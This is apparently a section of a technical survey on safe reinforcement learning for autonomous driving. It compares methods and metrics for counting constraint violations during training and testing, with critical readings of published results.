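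| EPO | 685 ± 3 | 5.4 ± 0.5 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

The two methods that intervene in the car's actions, Safety Layer and Recovery RL, had the most violations. Measured against the 500-step maximum for a SpeedLimit episode, the car was speeding about 15% of the time with Safety Layer and about 37% with Recovery RL. The paper's text gives both as around 10%, which doesn't match its results. The car can always obey this limit by slowing down, so all of these violations were avoidable.

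On MetaDrive, Recovery RL reached the destination most often but also had the highest cost. Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost and the lowest success rate. Its intervals overlap EPO's on both measures, so five seeds don't establish which of the two is better. The Lagrangian result is even less certain, because its interval runs from about 4 to 14.

No method met the limit that the researchers set for the penalty methods. That limit was a discounted cost of 0.1, which corresponds to a total cost of roughly 1 per full MetaDrive episode and 0.5 per SpeedLimit episode. Even Feasible Actor-Critic had more than three times that cost on MetaDrive, and EPO had more than ten times that cost on SpeedLimit. The comparison ranks methods by how far they reduce cost, but none of them achieved the near-zero cost that Zhang and colleagues want for driving.

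They offer an explanation for each result but tested only some of these explanations. They attribute Safety Layer's violations to errors in its linear model and to looking only one step ahead, and Recovery RL's mainly to errors in the risk estimate. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. Comparing predicted and actual risk from the same states would have tested the explanation for Recovery RL.

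The researchers varied the learning rate of the penalty weight and found that higher values could sharply worsen the results, especially for Feasible Actor-Critic. They also varied κ in EPO. If κ was too small, cost might not come down, but all sufficiently large values gave almost identical learning curves. These tests support the claim that EPO is easier to tune, but they don't prove the further claim that its constant training objective explains its good results. EPO was the researchers' own method, and they ran it on only two tasks.

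The cost rates on SpeedLimit, 0.33 for Safety Layer and 0.43 for Recovery RL, need a different correction because they include the first fifth of training, when neither method intervened. If the car sped almost constantly then, as it did when trained without constraints, that period alone would add about 0.2 to each rate. Evaluators should report violations separately for the periods before and after a safety mechanism is switched on.

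Later evidence partly supports SafeRL-Kit's results. Recovery RL also did little to reduce cost in a 2023 MetaDrive test by Linrui Zhang and colleagues, but Zhang also led SafeRL-Kit, so this isn't an independent replication. A 2024 comparison by Hu and colleagues listed Feasible Actor-Critic with a cost of 3.29 and a success rate of 68%, the same figures SafeRL-Kit published. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match so closely. If Hu and colleagues reused the earlier result, their finding that PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than Feasible Actor-Critic may compare runs with different traffic or training settings.

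### Warning the agent before contact

Because a critic trained on a binary cost has few examples to learn from once crashes become rare, the policy can drift back into unsafe driving. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this with a method called safe set actor-critic (SSAC). It uses a safety index φ, which rises as the car gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster:

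$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-D^{n}-k\dot D$$

D is the distance to the obstacle, Ḋ is its rate of change and d_min is the smallest safe distance. The designer chooses σ, n and k. The policy must then satisfy

$$\phi(s') \le \max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0\}$$

where s′ is the next state. If the index is positive, it must fall by at least η in each step until it reaches zero, and after that it must stay at or below zero.

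In SSAC, one network learns how each action changes the index φ, though the index is not learned. A second network sets a penalty weight for each state, as in Feasible Actor-Critic. The algorithm can compute the change in φ from two successive observations, so the agent learns, without hitting a barrier, that driving fast towards one is dangerous.

For a stationary obstacle, with n = 1, σ = 0 and d_min = 2 metres, the index becomes 2 − D + kv, where v is the car's speed. If the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² and k = 1, a car travelling at 10 m/s has an index of zero when it is 12 metres from the obstacle. Even under full braking, the index then rises at 5 per second, because the distance shrinks by 10 metres per second while the speed term falls by only 5, so no action satisfies the constraint. With k = 2, the speed term falls by 10 per second, and full braking keeps the index from rising at any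 speed up to 10 m/s. This choice is more cautious, since the index at 10 m/s now reaches zero at 22 metres, although the car could brake from 12 metres and stop 2 metres short of the obstacle.

The guarantee depends on the designer getting this right. It assumes that some action satisfies the constraint from every starting state, that actions have predictable results, and that the car can observe the distance and closing speed of other vehicles. The car must also start in a safe state, and the policy must satisfy the constraint everywhere, which a trained network may not do.

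Ma and colleagues first tested SSAC on four Safety Gym tasks with the simple point robot. After a few violations early in training, SSAC had none, while CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian still had a small number even with the limit set to zero. SSAC also earned less reward than some of these baselines, partly because the baselines cut across hazards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the information it received, because SSAC learned from distances and closing speeds while the baselines learned from a cost that appeared only after an unsafe action. The test would have been fairer if every method had received the same early warning.

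The driving test used SUMO, a traffic simulator, and a model of a real intersection. The car had to follow a set path, with a left turn as the hardest case, and avoid vehicles that SUMO controlled. About 0.5% of steps still had a cost. The researchers watched the simulation and saw that other vehicles sometimes drove into the car after it had stopped. They tried to make SUMO's vehicles more cautious, without success. Such collisions are a reasonable explanation for the remaining cost, but the researchers don't say how many of the collisions happened this way. They also state elsewhere that SSAC's cost rate converged to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.5%.

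They then ran the finished policy on a controller from a real autonomous vehicle. A computer simulated the traffic and sent observations to the controller, which sent back steering and acceleration commands. This hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal problems with converting the network or running it on the vehicle's computer. It used no physical car, so it provides no evidence about tyres, brakes or real sensors.

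The researchers show SSAC slowing and then passing an oncoming vehicle in one episode and waiting for it in another, while CPO turned too little and collided. The episodes were selected, so they illustrate what the policies can do but don't establish a collision rate. The researchers also added noise to the observations, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 metres for other vehicles' positions and 0.2 m/s for their speeds, and the policy still satisfied the index constraint.

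### Checks computed from a vehicle model

Designers can rule out unsafe actions from the start if they already know how the car moves. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies of this approach. Before the car acts, a program computes every state the action could lead to, allowing for disturbances. The program accepts the action only if all those states are safe and each leaves the car with a safe way to continue.

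Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 10.6 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². If it coasts for a tenth of a second, it will be 9.6 metres away and need 10 metres to stop, so the program rejects coasting. The car must brake at about 2 m/s² or more. The studies handle this in three ways:

- Action replacement substitutes another safe action, such as full braking or a random choice between 2 and 5 m/s².
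- Action projection picks the nearest safe action, here braking at 2 m/s².
- Action masking lets the policy choose only from the range between 2 and 5 m/s² in the first place.

All three prevent violations during and after training, provided the car starts in a state the program can verify as safe and the model covers everything the real car and its surroundings might do. If the real brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car in this example needs 12.5 metres to stop and will crash even though the program approved every action. A designer can allow for weak brakes or slippery roads by assuming the worst case, but the car must then always drive more cautiously.

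Safety guarantees also depend on assumptions about other road users. Krasowski and colleagues explain that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by someone else as violations. Under such a definition, the collisions in which SUMO vehicles hit SSAC's stationary car would not count. A provably safe method may therefore still have a collision rate above zero, and readers should check which collisions the proof covers.

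Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All the protected agents stayed safe, while unprotected ones violated the constraints even after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking and required fewer interventions.

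They also tested what the agent should learn after an intervention. The best option was to keep the agent's original action in the training data and subtract a penalty from the reward. With this penalty, agents using replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unprotected agent. Without it, an agent may have little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the check removes their consequences. These results come from small control problems, so they don't show which approach works best in traffic.

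The survey includes several driving applications, including a projection method tested in simulated highway driving and on a small-scale physical racing car, the F1TENTH. For an evaluator, the share of steps with an intervention is as important as the violation count. If a car has no violations but the program intervenes at 30% of steps, much of the car's safety comes from the program, and the policy may be dangerous without it.

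The main practical difficulty is computation. Krasowski and colleagues put the limit for exact Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at about four state dimensions. Approximations based on sets of reachable states scale better but can't represent every shape of safe region. Barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, learned the reachability value from camera images and speed instead of using a vehicle model. Their system, SAGE, switches from a policy for fast driving to a safety policy when the learned value of the proposed action falls below a margin. Recovery RL hands over control in the same way, but SAGE's critic learns from the distance to the road edge at every step. It can therefore learn about danger from near misses, without the actual violations that Recovery RL's critic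 needs.

Without the model, the method also loses its hard guarantee, because the network may be wrong. It still needs the distance to the road edge, at least during training. Chen and colleagues tested its learning rule on two small problems with known safe regions, where it was more accurate than two alternatives trained on the same data. On Safety Gym, SAGE had significantly fewer violations than other constrained methods. In Learn-to-Race, a realistic racing simulator, it achieved the best result reported at the time, but the researchers stress that it was "by no means free from failure".

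*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) extends learned reachability to unfamiliar tracks. Its safety value for F1TENTH racing at up to 10 m/s was trained on 20 tracks in about an hour and tested on three others. The network takes an overhead image of the track that covers more ground as the car speeds up, so it includes enough of the track ahead to determine whether the car can still turn or stop. The researchers rejected lidar scans because sharp bends can hide the track beyond them. Without the safety filter, the car had three collisions in its first lap. However, that controller followed the racing line at maximum speed regardless of danger, so almost any competent filter should improve on it, and a trained policy would be a harder test.

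### Learning from recorded driving

Offline reinforcement learning avoids exploration altogether. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded driving and never controls the car during training, so it causes no violations in that period, though the recordings may contain many by whoever was driving. Because the algorithm can't try an action to see what happens, its estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the recordings.

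Wang and Zhang (2026) present MoViL in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method starts with all states that aren't themselves violations, then repeatedly removes those from which the recorded actions rarely lead to another remaining state. After ten rounds, the states left should allow at least ten more safe steps. A separate policy imitates recorded episodes with high reward and low cost. When the car drives, a network checks the policy's action. If the action fails, MoViL chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten similar actions.

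The proof that this recovers a safe region assumes that actions have predictable results, that network errors are small, and that the recorded drivers chose a safe action often enough in every state of the region. If no recorded driver braked hard from a certain state, MoViL may class that state as unsafe even though a better driver could have stopped. Traffic also violates the assumption of predictable results, because another car may or may not pull out.

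Wang and Zhang checked the learned region on a simple car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle. MoViL wrongly classed 0.42% of unsafe states as safe, the kind of error that leads to crashes, and 0.62% of safe states as unsafe. FISOR, an earlier offline method based on reachability, wrongly classed 5.52% of safe states as unsafe but no unsafe states as safe. MoViL's region was more accurate overall.

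Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) introduce FOCAL in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. The method estimates whether each recorded state is feasible, then moves the policy towards higher reward in feasible states and less severe violations in infeasible ones, while keeping it close to the recorded actions. When driving, FOCAL generates several actions and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those it predicts are safe. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering reduces violations but does not eliminate them, because the critics learn from limited data.

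Both studies used the same nine MetaDrive tasks from DSRL, a collection of recorded data, with three training runs and 20 test episodes per run. Reward is scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest episode rewards in the recordings. Cost is divided by the limit, which was 10 for Wang and Zhang and 5 for Keswani and colleagues. The last column shows the undivided cost per episode.

| Study | Method | Scaled reward | Cost divided by limit | Cost per episode |
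|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | MoViL | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Wang and Zhang | FISOR | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| Wang and Zhang | CPQ | −0.06 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Keswani and colleagues | FOCAL | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Keswani and colleagues | FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Keswani and colleagues | CPQ | −0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

MoViL's large apparent advantage over FOCAL is uncertain because the two results come from separate experiments. Both studies also tested FISOR, and its cost per episode was three times as high in one as in the other, which may be due to its settings or the training runs. This makes it risky to rank methods across papers, and comparisons within each study are more reliable. MoViL had a higher average reward than FISOR and less than a tenth of its cost. On MetaDrive, FOCAL had about the same reward as FISOR and nearly three times its cost, so FOCAL's advantages on other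 tasks don't carry over to driving.

CPQ, which penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions, met the cost limit on all nine tasks but hardly performed them. Its reward was lower than any in the recordings.

FOCAL also met the limit on average in every task, but not in every run. On one hard road layout, its three runs averaged 0.89 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Three numbers with that mean and spread can't all be 1 or less, so at least one trained policy exceeded the limit. At least one also exceeded it on a second hard layout. Keswani and colleagues note that the benchmark measures only average episode cost, even though their method is designed for safety in each state. MoViL's results also measure only average episode cost, so neither study shows which MetaDrive states its policies still crash from.

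## Counting violations while the agent is still learning

Two training methods can produce equally safe policies after very different numbers of crashes. Researchers have four main measures of safety during training, in increasing detail: the cost rate over the whole run, the running total of violations, the cost in each third of training, and the largest number of consecutive unsafe steps.

### From a cost rate to a count

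A cost rate looks small because it is an average per step. With a binary cost, a rate of 0.02 over a million training steps means 20,000 unsafe steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the car has spent 33 minutes in violation.

If each unsafe step costs 1, a cost rate of 0.02 over a million steps means 20,000 unsafe steps. Those could be 20,000 separate brief contacts, or about 67 incidents in which the car sat against a barrier for 300 steps. In SMARTS, where each unsafe event costs 10, the same rate would mean 2,000 events.

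Rounding can also hide large differences. In SafeRL-Kit, Feasible Actor-Critic and EPO both have a cost rate of 0.01 on MetaDrive over a million steps. A rate that rounds to 0.01 could mean anywhere from 5,000 to 15,000 unsafe steps, so evaluators should publish the count as well as the rate.

### Final cost and training cost

Zhang and colleagues published both final costs and cost rates for the five methods in SafeRL-Kit. The table compares them on SpeedLimit, assuming each final episode is 500 steps long.

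| Method | Unsafe steps in final episodes | Cost rate | Unsafe steps in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 15% | 33% | 165,000 |
| Recovery RL | 37% | 43% | 215,000 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5% | 6% | 30,000 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 1.6% | 7% | 35,000 |
| EPO | 1.1% | 2% | 10,000 |

For every method, the share of unsafe steps in the final episodes is lower than the cost rate over training. With Safety Layer, the car was speeding on about 15% of steps at the end, but the method's reported cost rate is 33%. The relative gap is wider for the Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic, whose cost rates are about four times their final share of unsafe steps.

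This reading assumes that the cost rate covers all of training, which Zhang and colleagues don't state but their figures support. If the rate were the final cost divided by the length of the final episodes, those episodes would have lasted about 121 steps with the Lagrangian method and 435 with Recovery RL. That difference is implausible because the two cars earned similar rewards, 566 and 624, and the Lagrangian car was slower.

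The late start of Safety Layer's correction supports the same conclusion. The correction was off for the first 100,000 steps. If the car was speeding throughout them, the remaining 65,000 unsafe steps fell in the last 400,000, a rate of 16%, which is close to the 15% in the final episodes. On this estimate, most of the gap comes from the period before the correction began, and the method improved little afterwards.

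The training figures also show differences between methods that the final episodes don't. EPO's final cost of 5.4 is within the Lagrangian method's confidence interval of about 4 to 10. But EPO's cost rate during training is 0.02 and the Lagrangian method's is 0.06, each with a margin of 0.01, so these intervals don't overlap. A developer who trains only in simulation could call the two methods equally safe on this task, but one who trains on a real car should prefer EPO.

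Many published results, including those of Gronauer for Bullet-Safety-Gym, allow no such comparison because they measure safety only at the end of training.

### When the violations happen

A running total of unsafe steps shows whether the agent is becoming safer. The evaluator plots this total against the number of training steps, and the slope between any two points is the cost rate over that stretch. The curve flattens if violations become rarer and stays straight if the agent keeps breaking the rule as often as it did at the start.

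A table of violations in each third of the run gives the same information. Suppose agents A and B each commit 18,000 violations in 900,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.02. Agent A commits 15,000 in the first third, 2,500 in the second and 500 in the last, while agent B commits 6,000 in each. The harm so far is the same, but in another 300,000 steps at their latest rates, agent A would add 500 violations and agent B would add 6,000.

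Averages over a third of training can still hide swings between cautious and reckless phases. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, therefore also considers the largest violation during training and the distribution of episode costs around the limit. Its plots cover 10 million steps on each of four tasks, with five seeds, but omit values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Omitting these values may make a plot of rewards easier to read, but it may also remove the worst crashes from a plot of violations.

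### The longest unbroken violation

Neither the cost rate nor the running total distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Write l for the number of steps in an episode τ, m for its longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and D for a batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates. Then

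$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{MCC}_D\right]$$

For each episode, the evaluator divides the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. A batch's score is the highest result among its episodes, and EMCC is the average score over many batches. For example, two 100-step episodes with ten unsafe steps each have the same cost rate, 0.10, but the episode scores 10/100 = 0.10 if those steps are consecutive and 1/100 = 0.01 if they are all isolated.

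Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, because dangerous early exploration might not show in a single figure if later training is safer. In their experiments, they also average only the worst tenth of batches.

They compared five methods with three seeds each. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn only from fresh batches, while SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB and WCSAC reuse stored experience. SAC-LB replaces the adjustable penalty weight with a barrier that grows steeply near the limit, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. None of the tasks involved a car. In Circle2D, which the researchers designed for quick tests, an agent gains reward by approaching the centre of a circular zone but incurs a cost for entering it. The table gives some results from Circle2D's hardest level and from two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

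| Task and cost limit | Method | Cost rate | EMCC in each third | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.0 |
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.7 |
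| PointCircle1, limit 25 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | CPO | 0.01 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 42.6 |
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 57.1 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate on Circle2D, but WCSAC's worst violations in the last third of training were two and a half times as long as CPO's. WCSAC's final policy was still much safer than CPO's. An evaluator who saw only the final cost would not know that WCSAC had stayed inside the forbidden zone for half an episode at a time during training.

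Eckel and colleagues conclude that methods using fresh batches become safer as training goes on, while those reusing experience show no clear trend. There are exceptions among the fresh-batch methods. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC on PointGoal1 rose from 0.34 in the first two thirds of training to 0.39 in the last third.

A more serious problem with comparing the two groups is that their batches differ in size. Methods using fresh experience collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the others collected one. The maximum of many episodes tends to be higher than the value of one, even if the driving is identical. Suppose one episode in 100 scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. The average over the worst tenth of batches is then 0.05 with one episode per batch and about 0.48 with ten.

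The difference in batch size puts TRPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage on PointCircle1, where each of its batches had 20 episodes. This may explain some or all of why its EMCC was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's. The Circle2D result is more convincing, because CPO had a lower EMCC than WCSAC despite its larger batches. A fair comparison would calculate EMCC over groups with the same number of episodes for every method.

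A policy that ignores the rule can also have a low EMCC. On levels 1 to 3 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the second and last thirds of training because its agent took the shortest route, straight through the forbidden zone. On level 3, the crossing took nine steps out of 50 in every episode, and the final cost was well above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and advise reading EMCC together with the average cost.

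### Whether longer violations are worse

EMCC is based on the premise that one prolonged violation is more harmful than several brief ones. Eckel and colleagues add that brief violations are more useful for learning, because an agent that keeps touching the edge of a forbidden zone learns where the edge is. They illustrate this with maps of where the agents went, but don't test whether shorter violations lead to better policies.

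The premise that longer violations are worse suits rules about speed or position. Driving above the speed limit for 50 consecutive steps endangers others more than briefly exceeding it, and staying in the oncoming lane is worse than touching the line.

The premise often fails for collisions, since a single step of impact may do all the harm. A 1,000-step episode scores 0.001 if the car hits a pedestrian at 15 metres per second and is no longer in contact one step later, but 0.3 if the car rests gently against a kerb for 300 steps.

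Dividing by episode length causes a further distortion if the episode ends at the first collision, as in SMARTS. The longest run is then always one step, so a crash at step 10 scores 0.1, a crash at step 200 scores 0.005, and EMCC measures only how early the car crashed. The division is useful because early endings also make total cost misleadingly low. In a hopping-robot task where episodes can end early, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB in the first third of training, largely because its episodes were shorter, and EMCC corrected for this (0.85 against 0.76). Measuring collisions still requires a count of separate impacts and the speed of each, so EMCC is better kept for lane departures and speeding.

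### Planning with a cautious model

An agent that can predict what an action will do doesn't have to try it to find out. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this to reduce violations during training. Their method, CAP, learns a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions and chooses actions by simulating them in the model. The weakness of such planning is that the model may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so a plan with no predicted violations may still cause one. CAP therefore adds a charge for uncertainty to the predicted cost:

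$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a)$$

The term u measures how uncertain the model is. For images, CAP trains five small prediction networks and uses their disagreement. The weight κ sets the degree of caution. After each episode, CAP compares the real cost J with the limit d and updates

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J-d)\bigr)$$

where α is a small step size. If the car breaks the rule more than the limit allows, the planner becomes more cautious.

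The vehicle test was Car-Racing, a simulation that shows the track from above in images of 64 by 64 pixels and uses a new track for every episode. The agent controls steering, acceleration and braking. Each step in which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is zero. To choose actions, CAP samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keeps the 100 with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to meet the limit. If fewer than 100 meet it, CAP keeps the 100 with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences around the ones it kept, for ten rounds in all.

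In the table, a violation is any 1,000-step training episode with at least one skid. FOCOPS is a model-free constrained method.

| Method | Training steps | Final return | Final cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| CAP, κ fixed at 1 | 200,000 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 of 200 |
| CAP, κ fixed at 0.1 | 200,000 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 of 200 |
| CAP, κ fixed at 0 | 200,000 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 of 200 |
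| FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 of 200 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 of 200 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |

The uncertainty penalty reduced the number of violations from 184, with κ at zero, to 93. FOCOPS needed five times as many steps to match CAP's return and committed 581 violations in that time, though its violation rate fell from 0.86 per episode in the first 200 episodes to 0.51 in the next 800.

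PPO-Lagrangian's curve became completely flat after 200 episodes because the car had stopped moving. This is why a violation curve needs a measure of driving beside it, such as reward or distance. (In an appendix, Ma, Bastani and colleagues write that CAP had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian, which contradicts their own results.)

CAP's adjustable κ was a compromise between safety and reward. Compared with the adjustable version, fixing κ at 1 led to a third as many violations but little driving, and fixing it at 0.1 earned more reward with 60% more violations. κ, like λ in the Lagrangian methods, can never fall when the limit is zero, so the Car-Racing experiment didn't test whether CAP can recover from being too cautious.

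Counting episodes also gives an episode with one skid the same weight as an episode with 200. Unconstrained PPO violated the rule in 196 of its first 200 episodes, not far above FOCOPS's 172, but PPO's average cost at that point was 225 per episode, compared with 3.9 for FOCOPS.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, every policy during training meets its limit on expected cost, provided that the world has finitely many states and that u is large enough. Their formula is

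$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4KSA}{\delta}}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of training episodes, n is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. They tested CAP on random 8-by-8 grids with four actions, 30 rounds of training and 500 steps per round. That gives each of the 256 combinations of state and action about 59 visits on average. With δ = 0.1, u is then about 1.3, although the prediction error it is supposed to bound can't exceed 1. Even after all the training, the formula would treat the model as if it knew nothing.

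The researchers accept that the formula is too cautious to use and replace it with κ/√n. With this version, CAP had no violations in 100 random grids, while about ten of 30 policies planned without the penalty exceeded the limit. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but it isn't explained by the theorem, which doesn't apply to κ/√n when κ changes during training.

### Limiting how far exploration can go

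An agent can also explore more carefully without a model of the world. COX-Q, which Li, Kooij and Spaan introduced with their SMARTS experiments, builds on optimistic exploration. In ordinary optimistic exploration, the agent shifts each action away from what its current policy proposes and towards actions that might earn more reward. It estimates reward optimistically, raising the estimate most where its reward critics disagree, so the shift tends to favour actions whose reward is uncertain. Ordinary optimistic exploration has no safeguard against shifts that steer the car into danger.

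COX-Q changes both the direction and the size of the shift. In states where the expected future cost exceeds the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would increase the estimated cost or reduce the estimated reward. It then sets the size η* as follows:

$$\eta^*=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } k<0\\ \min\{\eta,\ (d-Q_c)/k\} & \text{if } k>0 \text{ and } Q_c\le d\\ 0 & \text{if } k>0 \text{ and } Q_c>d\end{cases}$$

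Here η is the largest shift allowed, Q_c is the expected future cost of the policy's own action, and k is how fast that cost rises along the chosen direction. Suppose the limit is 10, Q_c is 8 and k is 4. The agent may then shift the action by at most half a unit. If Q_c is already 11, the agent makes no shift that would raise the cost.

In SMARTS, the researchers trained each method once per scenario, for 512,000 steps. The table gives the number of collisions and road departures during training, then in 2,000 test episodes.

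| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID-Lagrangian | 3,697 / 427 | 4,969 / 205 | 5,513 / 286 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 / 196 | 1,755 / 35 | 1,965 / 57 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 193 | 739 / 24 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 100 | 3,589 / 19 | 3,837 / 33 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 103 | 1,123 / 14 | 1,794 / 21 |

ORAC explores optimistically with no limit on cost, so it is the best comparison for COX-Q's new exploration rule. COX-Q had between 31% and 52% of ORAC's unsafe events during training, and its test results were as good or better. ORAC's cars also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking tests, which never happened with COX-Q.

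CAL, which estimates cost conservatively and doesn't explore optimistically, had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios. Across the three, COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events than CAL in training and 115 fewer in 6,000 test episodes. If the training events were real and all events were equally bad, COX-Q would make up for the extra 624 only after about 33,000 episodes of driving. Simulated events do no harm, so COX-Q is the better choice for training in a simulator. But a single run per method is weak evidence for differences this small, and the gap between CAL and COX-Q in overtaking (1,544 against 1,665) could easily reverse with another seed.

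The SMARTS experiment also left part of COX-Q untested. The expected cost stayed above the limit of 0.01 throughout training, so the rule for using the remaining budget gradually had nothing to work with. The researchers also switched off a mechanism that shrinks the largest allowed shift when recent costs have been too high, because it would have reduced exploration to nothing. The results show that COX-Q can reduce crashes compared with unrestricted optimism, but not that it can keep a driving agent within a chosen cost limit while the agent learns.

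On tasks with simulated robots that must stay below a speed threshold, COX-Q kept training cost near or below the limit. On the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, two of which use the car, the exploration rule made little difference. The directions that improved reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, so the rule rarely had a conflict to correct.

### What theory promises when every step counts

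Xiong and colleagues prove how many violations an agent must expect if it starts with no knowledge of which states or actions are safe. Their measure adds up the amount by which each state's cost c exceeds a threshold τ, over all H steps of all K episodes:

$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\{0,\ c(s_h^k)-\tau\}$$

The proposed algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe until its measured cost shows otherwise, and it records which states have followed each action. It marks the unsafe states, then works backwards, marking any state from which every action might lead to a marked state. The agent then chooses only among actions that have not led to a marked state so far.

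Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total violation is at most

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$$

with high probability, where T is the total number of training steps. For long training runs the first term dominates. Four times as many steps then allow only twice the violation, so the slope of the curve falls towards zero although the total keeps growing.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Any method whose expected reward falls short of the best safe policy's by at most about 4% of the maximum will accumulate on the order of √(ST) violations in some environment. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot avoid violations entirely, because it has to enter some unsafe states to discover that they are unsafe. CAP's seemingly stronger theorem covers expected cost and applies only once some policy meets the inflated constraint, and there may be no such policy before the agent has any data.

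The bound on total violation is better for collisions. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount g, the total is at most about S/g + S²AH², however long training lasts. A binary collision cost with a threshold of zero meets this condition with g = 1, so the cumulative violation curve eventually becomes flat.

The bound is far too large to use as a forecast. The second term arises because the agent may have to discover each possible consequence of each action separately, and each unexpected outcome can affect up to a whole episode. For a braking task with 100 distances, 100 speeds, ten levels of braking and 50 steps per episode, S²AH² is 2.5 trillion, while a typical training run has a few million steps. If each action had only one possible result, the same argument would give SAH², or 250 million. In practice, an evaluator can use the theory to predict the shape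 of the violation curve but has to measure its height.

### Choices that change the count

**How much training to compare.** A cost rate of 0.02 means 20,000 unsafe steps in a run of a million and 200,000 in the 10 million steps that the Safety Gym baselines used, so evaluators should compare violations after the same number of steps. But an agent that learns slowly can have few violations only because it can't do the task yet. In another of the CAP experiments, a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS had no violations in their first 100,000 steps because neither had learned to run. By a million steps, they had 108 and 203 violations, respectively.

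It is also useful to compare how many violations each method commits before it first reaches a chosen level of performance. On Car-Racing, CAP committed 93 violations and FOCOPS 172 over the same number of steps, but at roughly equal return the counts were 93 and 581. If methods use time steps of different lengths, they should be compared at equal driving time rather than equal steps.

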